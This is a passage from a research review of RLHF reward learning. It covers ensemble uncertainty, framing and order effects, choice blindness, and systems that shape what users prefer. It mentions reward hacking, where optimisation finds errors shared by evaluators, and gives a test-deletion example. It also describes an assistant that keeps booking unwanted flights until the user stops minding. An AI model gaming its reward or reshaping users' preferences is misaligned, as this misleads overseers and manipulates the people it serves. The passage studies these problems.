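An acquisition rule based on disagreement tends to skip comparisons on which all ensemble members share an error, so it may never select the ones that involve the lists. If half of a policy's responses are lists, then half of random pairs will compare a list with something else. Including some random questions in online training is therefore a useful check on the ensemble.

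Recent work has refined these methods, but the problem remains. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single reward with a probability distribution and uses it to derive one adjusted reward for the policy to maximise. This provides a firmer mathematical basis for caution, but the adjustment can reflect only the uncertainty that the distribution contains. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that evaluators with different models or random seeds may still make the same errors on the responses that optimisation finds.

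### Do people have fixed preferences to learn?

Everything so far has assumed that people have preferences before anyone asks about them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on decades of psychology to challenge this. People may choose A over B and then give B the higher score when they rate the two separately. They respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. On this view, people often form a preference when someone asks, using whatever comes to mind.

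If this is right, a learner can become certain of a pattern that its own way of asking created. Suppose people have no preference between two kinds of summary, but 60% pick whichever they see first. A learner that always shows the formal summary first will see it win about 600 of 1,000 comparisons and conclude that people like formality. Showing the summaries in random order would fix this case, since each kind would win about half the time. Survival and mortality rates are harder to handle, because averaging the answers to both wordings doesn't reveal which set of answers reflects what people want.

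*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adds evidence from choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their answer and then defend a choice they didn't make. In earlier studies, the swap also affected which faces people later preferred and how they intended to vote. In the paper's experiments on AI feedback, targeted swaps did far more damage than random errors at the same rate. Collecting more labels would average out only the random errors.

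One reply is that people's answers can change for good reasons. Someone may reasonably want a short summary on a busy morning and a thorough one before a meeting. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* accepts that people can legitimately weigh considerations differently in different contexts. A reward model can handle this if its input includes the context. The objection is also strongest for ambiguous questions and questions about values. Changing the order of the options is unlikely to make a programmer who wants working code start wanting the tests deleted.

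Another way to address misspecification is to change how people answer so that their answers fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained people to judge options the way the learning algorithm assumes, and separately tried rewording the question. Both could bring the answers closer to the assumed model and improve the learned reward, though the effect of rewording depended on the task and the model. This approach is reasonable when people agree on the goal and need help expressing it, but if they have not yet decided what they want, the training could determine it for them.

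*Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends the objection to systems whose behaviour shapes what people want. Such a system helps to produce the answers it learns from. Suppose one flight-booking assistant learns that Alice dislikes overnight flights and stops booking them, while another keeps booking them until she no longer minds. Both can end up with an accurate and confident model of her preferences, and she may give both the same rating. To tell them apart, a developer would need to know what she wanted before she used either one.
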